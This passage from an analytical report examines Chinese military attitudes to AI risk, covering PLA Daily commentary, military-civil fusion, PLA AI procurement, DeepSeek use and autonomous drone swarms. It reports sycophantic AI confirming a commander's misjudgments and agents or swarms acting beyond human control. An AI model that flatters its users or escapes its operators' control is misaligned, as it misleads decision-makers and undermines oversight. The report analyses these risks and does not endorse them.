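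### Chatbots, agents and humanoid robots

PLA Daily's later warnings are mostly about products that soldiers already use or soon might. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a June 2026 article about the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, and people tend to reward agreement. A commander who already favours a plan might therefore get an assessment that supports it and ignores the alternatives. The article warns of strategic as well as tactical miscalculation, because the PLA is bringing generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming. The worry is unusually specific, and civilian safety researchers would recognize it.

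A more mundane concern is that soldiers will leak secrets to chatbots. 何 and 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak"), describe a young member of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, who wanted a chatbot to improve his fitness training. His platoon leader stopped him as he was about to type in his unit's assessment standards. The young man offered to delete the app, but the platoon leader said there was no need, because AI "is our helper too". The unit now issues cards on what to check before asking a chatbot anything. One of its leaders says that soldiers should use AI without crossing the line or "losing control" (失控). Chinese discussions of runaway AI use the same term, but here it refers to careless use of a phone.

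The term has a more serious meaning in an August 2026 PLA Daily article, also carried by 中国军网, on military agents, which are AI systems that can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions with some independence. Kong Rui and two co-authors put loss of control first among the risks. They write that agents become less predictable as they become more autonomous, and that a misjudgment in battle could set off a "catastrophic chain reaction". They also worry about who is responsible when an agent decides to kill, and that commanders could lose their skills and be helpless when the system fails.

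Kong and colleagues write that ignoring the risks is unacceptable, but that giving up eating for fear of choking would be even worse. They want developers to build safety into every stage of the work, with "safety valves" and emergency mechanisms, and they want ethical red lines and a clear division of responsibility between people and machines. Their aim is to get the greatest possible effect from agents once the risks are under control. Their discussion of risk is the last of four parts, after three on what agents are, what technology they need and how to fight with them.

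PLA Daily has printed both warnings and encouragement about humanoid robots. In July 2025 Yuan Yi and two co-authors wrote that large-scale use could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", according to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*. They were partly concerned that such deaths would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. They argued that armed humanoids plainly violate science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they called for ethical and legal research. Another commentary praised the robots for combining "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence", according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*. In 2026 the newspaper urged researchers to move humanoid technology from laboratories to military training grounds more quickly,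 as TechSpot reports from a Reuters investigation. Different authors probably wrote these pieces, and the 2025 article did not call for a halt. The 2026 article gives no sign that the call for ethical research slowed anything down.

### Which dangers worry them

The table sorts the main worries by the three kinds of risk that the general argument about Beijing tends to run together.

| Kind of risk | What the writers fear | Where they say so | What they propose |
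| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | Bad data, unexplained outputs, weapons or agents that act against orders | Takagi's 2023 articles, CSET's journals, the articles on robots and agents | Better data, more testing, safety valves, a human in the loop |
| Escalation | Unintended first strikes, leaders who cannot keep up, models that confirm a commander's misjudgment | The same two collections, Rong and Hu, the article on sycophancy | Human decisions, better assessments, readiness for a surprise attack |
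| Loss of control of general AI | Systems more capable than people, which people cannot supervise | Rong and Hu, perhaps one author in CSET's journals | Oversight and alignment, without details |

Some entries could go in more than one row. Kong and colleagues use the words "loss of control" and "catastrophic", but they mean a military agent that misjudges a situation in battle. Such a malfunction might lead to escalation, and it does not require an AI more capable than its makers. The defence ministry's spokesperson used similar language in March 2026 when answering a question about American policy, calling for human control of weapons to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Leaks and fading skills do not fit in any of the rows.

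The first two rows draw on dozens of authors over several years, while the last draws mostly on a single newspaper page. One would expect roughly this imbalance from a military press, because officers are responsible for unreliable weapons in a way they are not for a runaway model in a commercial laboratory. The scarcity of articles about general AI is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese leaders are indifferent to it.

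### Caution, or a list of things to fix

In a 2020 paper for Brookings, Elsa Kania warned that the PLA might rush unsafe or untested weapons into service to gain an advantage, but was encouraged that Chinese military scientists had started to debate safety, law and ethics. That debate has since grown a great deal. It could reflect real caution, or the participants could be treating each danger as an engineering problem to solve so that they can build the weapons they want.

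Cautious authors and those who only want problems fixed would both write about unreliable AI, so their worries alone don't show which kind of author is writing. Their remedies are more useful evidence. An author who only wants problems fixed will ask for better data and more testing, while a cautious author should sometimes be willing to wait, or to do without a capability that works.

By that test, most of the writing looks like engineering. Writers in CSET's sample call AI a "double-edged sword" but appear to favor developing it, because they think it offers the PLA its best chance of winning. They propose to address the data shortage with simulations, help from commercial firms, and methods that learn from small samples. Some recommend giving drones more autonomy so that they can carry on without an operator when data links are jammed, which solves a capability problem by giving up some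 human control. Others would rather improve the links.

There is also some evidence of caution. Most of the writers who discuss AI's shortcomings doubt that anyone can use it responsibly and effectively in its current state, and at least one explicitly urges care in applying it. Better AI would resolve those doubts, but Yuan Yun and colleagues, in their 2019 column, reserved strategic decisions for humans no matter how good AI becomes.

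PLA Daily has often repeated a broader version of that position. A New Year's Eve 2024 article said that "AI must work in tandem with human decision-makers" and should enhance human agency, not replace it (quoted in The Star, *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number that explicitly left final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

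The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew over those years, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share that affirmed the commander's authority therefore rose only from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent, a much smaller increase than in the raw count. But enthusiasm for AI clearly did not displace the message. Lim treats the message as evidence of the institution's commitments and makes no claim about what individual officers believe.

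The commitment to final human authority still allows a machine to act alone most of the time. According to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), one PLA Daily author expected technology to push armies towards "human-on-the-loop" command, in which people supervise and can intervene but do not approve each step. Officers also have a professional interest in believing that machines cannot replace them.

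According to Lim, the newspaper gives professional reasons, namely that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Politics also plays a part. Xi has purged five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and Lim thinks he distrusts the army's competence and hopes AI will partly make up for it. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, also describes AI-driven wargames and planning as China's substitute for combat experience. If Lim and FPRI are right, command posts could come to depend more on AI just when fewer experienced people are left to notice its mistakes, even if PLA Daily keeps saying that only human commanders can bear responsibility for war.

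Escalation doesn't fit the engineering explanation well. Better testing may stop a drone from firing by accident, but it doesn't reduce the fear that an enemy's AI makes waiting too dangerous. A more capable and reliable system might even increase that fear. Rong and Hu recognize this, but still advise preparing for the other side's attack. Two civilian scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, reached a similar position in a 2025 article on American military AI. They argued that it raises the risk of nuclear war between China and the United States, and recommended that China greatly strengthen its own capacity for intelligentized war while also promoting global rules and cooperation with Washington. They appear to take the danger seriously, but the buildup they recommend would give American planners reason to make the same argument about China.

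## Military-civil fusion and the contract record

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop the AI that PLA writers want. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA therefore looks increasingly to commercial suppliers through the policy of military-civil fusion. That policy is also the basis for an argument that what civilian bodies say about safety may deserve less trust if civilian AI goes to the military.

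### How fusion became a national strategy

The idea behind military-civil fusion predates Xi. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging defence companies to make civilian and dual-use goods, which he hoped would help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi's version is more ambitious. He aims to integrate the defence and civilian sectors so closely that the PLA can draw on the whole country's technology.

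In January 2017 the Party's Politburo created a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) described it as the central agency for decisions and coordination, reporting to the Politburo and its Standing Committee. That October the Party wrote fusion into its constitution alongside six other strategies, including rural revitalization and sustainable development. Officials have since used the phrase less often in public. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they see no change in the policy's aims.

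Several agencies carry out the policy. A state administration for defence industry selects universities for joint programmes, and two departments of the Central Military Commission fund defence laboratories on campuses. The industry ministry oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep ties to the PLA. Local governments have their own industrial parks and schemes. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief co-written by Elsa Kania, described these local efforts as inconsistent, despite official talk of "top-level design".

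The commission's second full meeting called for the two sectors to share technology, capital, information, talent and equipment, according to China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration*. The most visible channel is procurement, where the PLA has been creating public platforms since 2015 for commercial firms to bid for its contracts. Another channel is joint laboratories. The search company Baidu and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, set up a laboratory that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. In December 2017 the cybersecurity company 360 opened a fusion centre in Sichuan to work on national cyber defence, according to Jamestown Foundation's *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*.

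Military-civil fusion gets part of its money from more than 35 investment funds set up since 2015, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion. CNAS was wary of that figure because some funds may have raised or spent less than they announced, or passed the money back to state-owned defence companies. China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021), an official text, calls for better common standards, which would make it easier to use parts designed for civilian customers in military equipment. Several hundred universities receive military funding, educate military students or do defence research. The PLA has held a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, co-organized with Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

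### How the American system compares

Chinese scholars also call the American system military-civil fusion, which they regard as the most advanced in the world. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked with universities and companies on breakthroughs such as the internet. The PLA has imitated DARPA's prize contests and has a "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen that resembles the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. CNAS judged that leading American technology companies were much more open about seeking military work than their Chinese counterparts, for whom visible ties to the PLA could be a liability abroad.

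The main difference is that an American company can go to court or to the press if it doesn't want military work. Chinese officials can coerce a company without any legal basis, and the Party has committees inside technology firms.

American companies can also face serious consequences for refusing. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its models, because the company would not remove safeguards against their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Asia Times, citing an article by Michael Gregory, reports that the US military nevertheless kept using Anthropic's Claude for targeting in Iran. Anthropic was able to refuse in public, which would be much riskier for a Chinese laboratory.

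### From fusion to attitudes about risk

If the PLA can obtain civilian AI models and research, nobody can rely on a Chinese laboratory's promise that its model is for civilian use only, and a civilian institute's better method for keeping AI agents obedient may end up making weapons more dependable. By this argument, a civilian body's assurances are less reliable in China than they would be in a country that kept its civilian and military sectors apart.

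Another argument is that China's leaders must care more about advantage than about caution, because they chose to speed up military adoption of AI when they could have separated civilian AI from the military.

Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law", and Vice President Mike Pence made a similar claim. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found no such law, and although China's legislature had been exploring a law on military-civil fusion since 2012, it had not passed one when CNAS wrote. China's national security and intelligence laws are vague enough to justify sweeping demands, but CNAS concluded that fusion relies more on incentives than on coercion.

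Even without a legal duty, some research relevant to safety reaches the PLA. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build an uncertainty-analysis module and a verification environment for deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the purpose was probably to assess the robustness of certain systems. This is the kind of transfer we would expect if the argument is right. But it also means that the PLA is paying someone to check its AI, which suggests that it is not indifferent to malfunction.

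How much fusion weakens an assurance depends on what the assurance promises. A promise about who will use a model means little once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and run it. But a promise about the developer's own conduct, such as testing models for deception before release, can still be true after the PLA adopts one, although the test results would no longer apply if a contractor retrained the model. A better reason to doubt such a promise is that officials could order the laboratory to break it, but they could do that even without a fusion policy.

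The argument about choice is weaker. The United States does not strictly separate civilian and military AI either, so the lack of separation in China is little evidence of Chinese attitudes in particular. An army can also buy from a commercial firm and still test what it buys, so giving up separation for speed does not have to mean giving up safety.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET conducted the largest public study of the PLA's AI suppliers. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked part of the data by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models and autonomous vehicles.

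The notices name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into three groups. One group, "nontraditional vendors," consists of companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of repeat winner | Organizations | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
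| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Those contracts accounted for nearly half of the roughly 1,600 that went to repeat winners, but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Research institutions won 423, almost half of which went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven. The researchers did not classify the 1,200 or so organizations that won only once, so the private share of all 2,857 awards is unknown.

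Traditional suppliers still lead. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and CETC alone won 90 contracts. Some of the "nontraditional" vendors are also less independent than that label implies. iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor, belonged to iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares to new owners who included iFlytek executives. Another nontraditional vendor, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, was founded by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and received heavy investment from two regional governments.

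The PLA published 1,039 of these purchasing notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (the study reports 16). The 2,090 notices that state a value total only $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The dataset excludes classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive systems.

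It is also unclear how much of this is due to fusion. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the policy with accelerating the PLA's modernization. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, noting that China's civilian technology sector grew enormously over the same two decades. Some of its firms might have sold AI to the PLA without special encouragement.

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This is probably the best evidence in the contract record that the PLA is in a hurry. But the researchers think many of the requests were for trials or prototypes, and that the PLA may not expect much from any single one. Building a cheap version quickly is also a reasonable way to find a system's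 flaws before relying on it.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and other open models

Chinese laboratories have made adoption easier by giving their models away. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most of them publish their code and weights. Other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A PLA unit can use such a model without the developer's help, and a foreign army could download the same files.

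Counts of PLA requests for these models vary. Reuters' *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) cites the same analysis but gives the number as "hundreds".

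*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) contains the best examples. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and for one to help with propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a network for practising attack and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, for modelling work with DeepSeek and Qwen.

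McFaul and Bresnick use these documents to argue for tighter limits on China's access to American chips, though they accept that the documents cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI. The examples make it fairly hard to trust any promise that a Chinese open model will stay in civilian hands. They are much weaker evidence about the laboratories, because most winners of DeepSeek contracts are private firms that adapt the model for a customer. Sun attributes this to the model being free, which gives the advantage to whoever can adapt and deliver it fastest. DeepSeek may have had no part in these sales, and it did not answer when Reuters asked about military use.

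Some PLA researchers have reservations about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite work suggesting that its V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The institutions that favour adopting DeepSeek also want the PLA to verify its claimed benefits and preserve human authority.

### Fusion on paper and in practice

CNAS called fusion "primarily aspirational" in 2021, and had considerable evidence for this. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Firms that wanted military contracts had to meet demanding licensing and secrecy requirements. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences, which excluded many of China's leading technology companies. State-owned enterprises still dominated the defence market, and many private firms could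 make more money elsewhere.

Companies do not always obey the state, either. When the Cyberspace Administration asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then printed it on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. Neither case involved the PLA, and CNAS did not regard them as proof of real independence, but they are evidence against the view that the state can simply collect whatever technology it wants.

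The PLA's penalties for suppliers are more recent evidence of friction. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports research that found at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026. Since 2024 the PLA has suspended or permanently barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity vendors. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, had clearance for classified work and some of the largest DeepSeek contracts. Sun reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. He concludes that the volume of contracts is a poor guide to what the PLA can do.

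The figures from 2019 are old, though, and fusion has probably become stronger since. In testimony to the same congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States. In CSET's data, nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, about the same as the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. Each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so the true rates are lower for everyone. State companies still face little competition for major weapons.

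The evidence of weak military-civil fusion is a good reason to doubt that every Chinese laboratory is an arm of the PLA. It does less to make promises of civilian use credible, because the PLA can adopt an open model even if fusion is failing.

### What a purchase reveals about fear

A request for proposals is good evidence of what some PLA unit wanted, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the product worked or that soldiers use it. For AI-enabled command, Nouwens suggests looking instead at civilian decision-making systems, whose success in China may indicate how soon the PLA could have a military version. That would still measure capability rather than attitudes to risk.

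The contracts reveal even less about whether Beijing fears a catastrophe. Most of the known purchases are of fairly narrow tools, such as translation software, simulators and image recognition. Such purchases, like PLA articles praising AI, would be unsurprising whether or not the government feared losing control of general AI. PLA decisions not to buy a system, or to delay one after it failed a safety test, would be more revealing, but published notices are unlikely to include them. Probasco and colleagues also did not count requests by task, so their study cannot show how much of the PLA's effort goes into testing.

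The penalties are also weak evidence of how the PLA views faulty AI, because it imposed them for cheating in bidding, not for product failures. This could mean the PLA cares more about corruption than about faulty AI, but it could equally mean the PLA deals with faulty products some other way.

The requests are more relevant to escalation. Some are for systems that would gather news, social media and business data, predict political tensions and help senior officers make strategic decisions. A wrong prediction could lead a commander to expect an attack that isn't coming. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying on AI to interpret world events could make a crisis harder to manage, and they recommend that Washington discuss such systems with Beijing.

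## Autonomous systems the PLA has tested, shown or exported

A working weapon is better evidence of the PLA's attitude to risk than an article or a purchase request, because the engineers who build it have to decide when a person can stop it. PLA Daily's writers can promise both speed and human control without making that decision.

Outsiders rarely see that part of the design. Often they have only evidence of advertised autonomy, which is what a maker or official claims. Demonstrated autonomy is what a machine did in front of a camera or a witness. Fielded autonomy is an autonomous function that an ordinary unit switches on and uses.

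The word "autonomous" also covers very different abilities. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes the designer of the GJ-1, an armed Chinese drone, who called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. Few people would worry about a drone landing itself, and the ability that matters most here is attacking a target without anyone's approval.

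### Drone swarms

In a swarm, drones exchange data and divide up the work, so an operator directs the group instead of flying each aircraft. The PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how one command post could coordinate dozens of drones, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. Chinese institutions now announce much larger swarms.

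In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles. How many flew in the test is unclear. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) describes footage of researchers monitoring the drones on a screen. Each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said drones under jamming could plan their own routes and keep searching an area, but did not say they could attack without permission.

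CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) shows a fuller demonstration from March of Atlas, a system made by the state-owned conglomerate CETC. Engineers set up three similar-looking targets on a test range. The system picked out the command vehicle, and a drone dived into it. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so a full launch takes almost two and a half minutes. One operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles.

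Zhang Wei, an engineer, says in the footage that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and announces "an autonomous strike". This is the clearest public case of a Chinese system selecting a target and hitting it, but it is less clear whether a person approved the attack. The footage shows an operator at work, and Zhang announces the strike before it happens, so someone had at least a moment to stop it. CCTV does not report whether the system needed human approval, how many attempts were made, or what the error rate was.

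One operator controlling 96 or 200 drones cannot steer each one or check every camera. But the ratio doesn't show how much authority the operator has given up. The operator could choose a single target and send the whole swarm at it, or release the swarm over a district to attack whatever it recognised as hostile.

CETC's engineers made a stronger claim on state television, saying that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "entirely on their own without human controls" (quoted in Hosford 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*). If the mission includes an attack, an operator who has lost contact cannot call it off, even if a ceasefire has begun. Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms have made similar ones, but this is weak corroboration because those firms also have products to sell. One of Hosford's examples,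 the small company Xuzhou Shuotai, advertises "autonomous target recognition" for a quadcopter and is probably looking for PLA contracts.

CETC's research institute was more modest in a September 2026 article, which *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarised in the state-run Global Times. The institute complained of hype in the industry and warned that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". It rated swarms of identical drones highly for recovering from losses and jamming, changing formation and sharing out tasks. But it said that swarms still struggle to recognise small targets in cluttered surroundings, and that groups mixing air, land and sea machines cope less well with jamming. Swarms that keep learning on their own during operations are still a goal. China's diplomats have listed this feature when describing the weapons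 they would ban.

These admissions deserve more weight than the television claims because they come from the maker of Atlas, though as a research institute it benefits if people believe that important problems remain.

Some Chinese researchers aim for more than the televised tests have shown. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises a Diplomat article on PLA-linked research into lethal swarms that could strike with minimal human oversight in urban fighting, particularly over Taiwan. CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026) reports that other researchers have borrowed from animal behaviour to coordinate drones and robots. These projects show what some institutes would like to build, so they are closer to the theory articles than to fielded weapons.

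### The September 2025 parade

On 3 September 2025 the PLA displayed many kinds of uncrewed equipment in Beijing. The table draws on Peng's *China's New Sword* (2025), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN; To Vima's *China Victory Day Parade*; and the defence publisher Janes.

| Machine | Purpose | What the source reports about control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked vehicles with anti-tank missiles | Scouting and close attack in support of tanks and infantry | Remote-controlled or autonomous (Peng) |
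| Anti-mine vessels | Finding and destroying underwater threats | Autonomous detection, according to a PLA officer (Peng) |
| "Robot wolves" of about 70 kg | Armed assault, reconnaissance, transport | They work in networks with soldiers (To Vima) |
| AJX002, a very large underwater drone | Long surveillance missions, threats to ships | Autonomous, to an unstated degree (Janes) |
| "Wingman" aircraft | Flying alongside crewed fighters | "Greater autonomy", according to a state-media commentator (Peng) |

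The entry for the missile vehicles could mean that a vehicle finds and fires on a tank by itself, or that it drives itself while a soldier aims and fires. Nobody can tell which from the parade because, as Kania points out, a machine's appearance does not reveal how autonomous it is. A photograph in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025) shows Xi Jinping reviewing the parade with an underwater drone and a GJ-11 stealth drone in the background, which is good evidence that the PLA wanted people to see the drones.

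Press descriptions of the robot wolves varied. Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025) reported that they "can hunt down enemy soldiers", which suggests more independence than To Vima's account of machines working alongside troops. *WarWolves* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says the robots "are not propaganda props" and that China is most likely to try out such machines in Taiwan. FDD expects poor communications and heavy early casualties in a war there. Both would give commanders a reason to let robots act alone, because remote control requires a working signal. The forecast is plausible, but it is not evidence that the robots can already choose whom to shoot.

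### What PLA units use

Uncrewed machines have reached ordinary units. In January 2026 CCTV showed a navy unit using one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, to play the enemy while ships practised shooting them down. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, think the most important change is that the PLA's annual training requirements now include drone warfare. They do not report whether the attack drones found their own targets. The same question applies to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they or their operators find a target.

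Other official footage is no clearer about autonomy. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat, but its one-sentence caption doesn't mention who or what chose the target. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes air force drones that gather intelligence for the army, navy and rocket force. Even basic facts can be uncertain, such as the GJ-11's take-off weight of over 10 tonnes, which is a commentator's preliminary estimate according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026).

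The US Defense Department has access to intelligence that journalists lack. Its latest annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, appeared in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. It describes a PLA that is experimenting with AI while still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. Uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, and China is investing in AI for them and for intelligence analysis, command decisions and cyber operations. The assessment's discussion of AI names no weapon in service that selects and attacks targets by itself, although an unclassified document might leave one out.

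In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded an "AI weapon", which the PLA's own dictionary defines as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Atlas did something close to that on a test range in March 2026, but CCTV's report does not mention any PLA unit that has Atlas in service.

People disagree about when a smart missile becomes an autonomous one, and China was working on missiles that recognise targets automatically well before the current concern about autonomous weapons. A senior designer at CASIC, a state missile maker, told reporters that commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time or use them in "fire-and-forget" mode. Commanders would then choose for each launch whether to control the missile after firing it, so an outsider could know everything about the missile and still not know which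 mode the PLA uses.

The PLA's purchase requests give some idea of what it wants next. Probasco and colleagues found one for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for communications for mixed swarms, and for robot dogs for surveillance. The American military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last.

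This might suggest that the PLA wants AI to find targets and people to decide whether to attack them, though the evidence is incomplete. The researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later paper and saw no classified documents, so the missing steps may appear in material they didn't cover. They also found requests to improve how torpedoes home in on targets and to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, which would affect what a weapon does after launch. In a later article, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they report that the PLA is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles. This claim also rests on procurement requests, so some of these projects may not have reached testing.

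The PLA's command habits could hold autonomy back more than its technology does. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily argued in November 2026 that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and pointed to Delta, a Ukrainian system that supports battlefield decisions. American analysts doubt that the Party will let front-line officers decide for themselves. If officers must ask permission, it would be odd for the Party to let drones attack without permission, unless its leaders trust software more than officers.

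### The 2019 export accusation

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, accused Chinese arms makers of selling Middle Eastern buyers drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy". He said the advertised abilities included targeted strikes. Kania, who reports the remark, notes that Esper did not specify the weapons and infers that he might have meant a product of the Chinese company Ziyan.

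Esper's wording supports only a claim about advertising. The sellers may have described the drone accurately, or exaggerated to win a customer. They may also have meant a drone that flies itself to a target a person has chosen. A contract specifying the function, a buyer's test results or an investigation of a strike would be better evidence, but Kania cites none of these. The accusation is therefore weak evidence that China exported a weapon able to kill without human approval, and no evidence that anyone used one.

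China's exports of armed drones in general are much better documented. The Pentagon lists ten countries that have received strike-capable Caihong or Wing Loong drones: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, Myanmar, Pakistan, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. By 2020 the maker of the Caihong drones had opened factories for its CH-4 model in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Kania thought that some advanced drones could be modified to rely less on remote control, and criticised Chinese sales to armies with little regard for the law of war. Such sales may well be irresponsible, but they are weak evidence of how China regards autonomous weapons if a foreign officer controls the drone and picks the target.

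### What would count as recklessness

Deploying an autonomous weapon is reckless when officials know, or have avoided finding out, that it is likely to attack the wrong people or that nobody can stop it. Autonomy alone does not make a deployment reckless. A vessel that destroys mines by itself, for example, keeps sailors out of danger, and its mistakes usually waste only an explosive charge and some time. To document a reckless deployment, an investigator would need to know how the unit used the weapon, how it had performed in tests and what officials had learned from those tests.

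The public evidence on these systems does not establish such a case. Atlas hit its target in a demonstration, but its test results are not public. The swarm that needs no signal would come closest if a unit had orders to let it attack in a city after losing contact. The only evidence so far is the engineers' claim that it can finish its mission.

When Kania warned in 2020 of a rush to field unsafe weapons, the PLA had published no policy on testing them and had no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. That is a reason for concern, but a military as secretive as the PLA could have strict unpublished rules. CETC's institute has called for more testing and more realistic drills, mainly so that swarms will be ready for combat sooner.

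Secrecy distorts the public record. State media can broadcast successful tests and leave out failures, which makes Chinese autonomy look more mature than it is, but the most advanced systems are probably classified, which makes it look less mature. Accidents may be hidden too, so the absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that the PLA has been careful. Neither China's defence ministry nor the arms maker Norinco replied when Reuters asked about their military use of AI.

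War would make some of this harder to hide, but the PLA has not fought one for decades. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of that war the most systematic by any outside power, but notes that China can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. No Chinese commander has yet had to decide in combat whether to let a swarm attack on its own after losing contact with it.

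## China's proposal to ban the use but not the development of autonomous weapons

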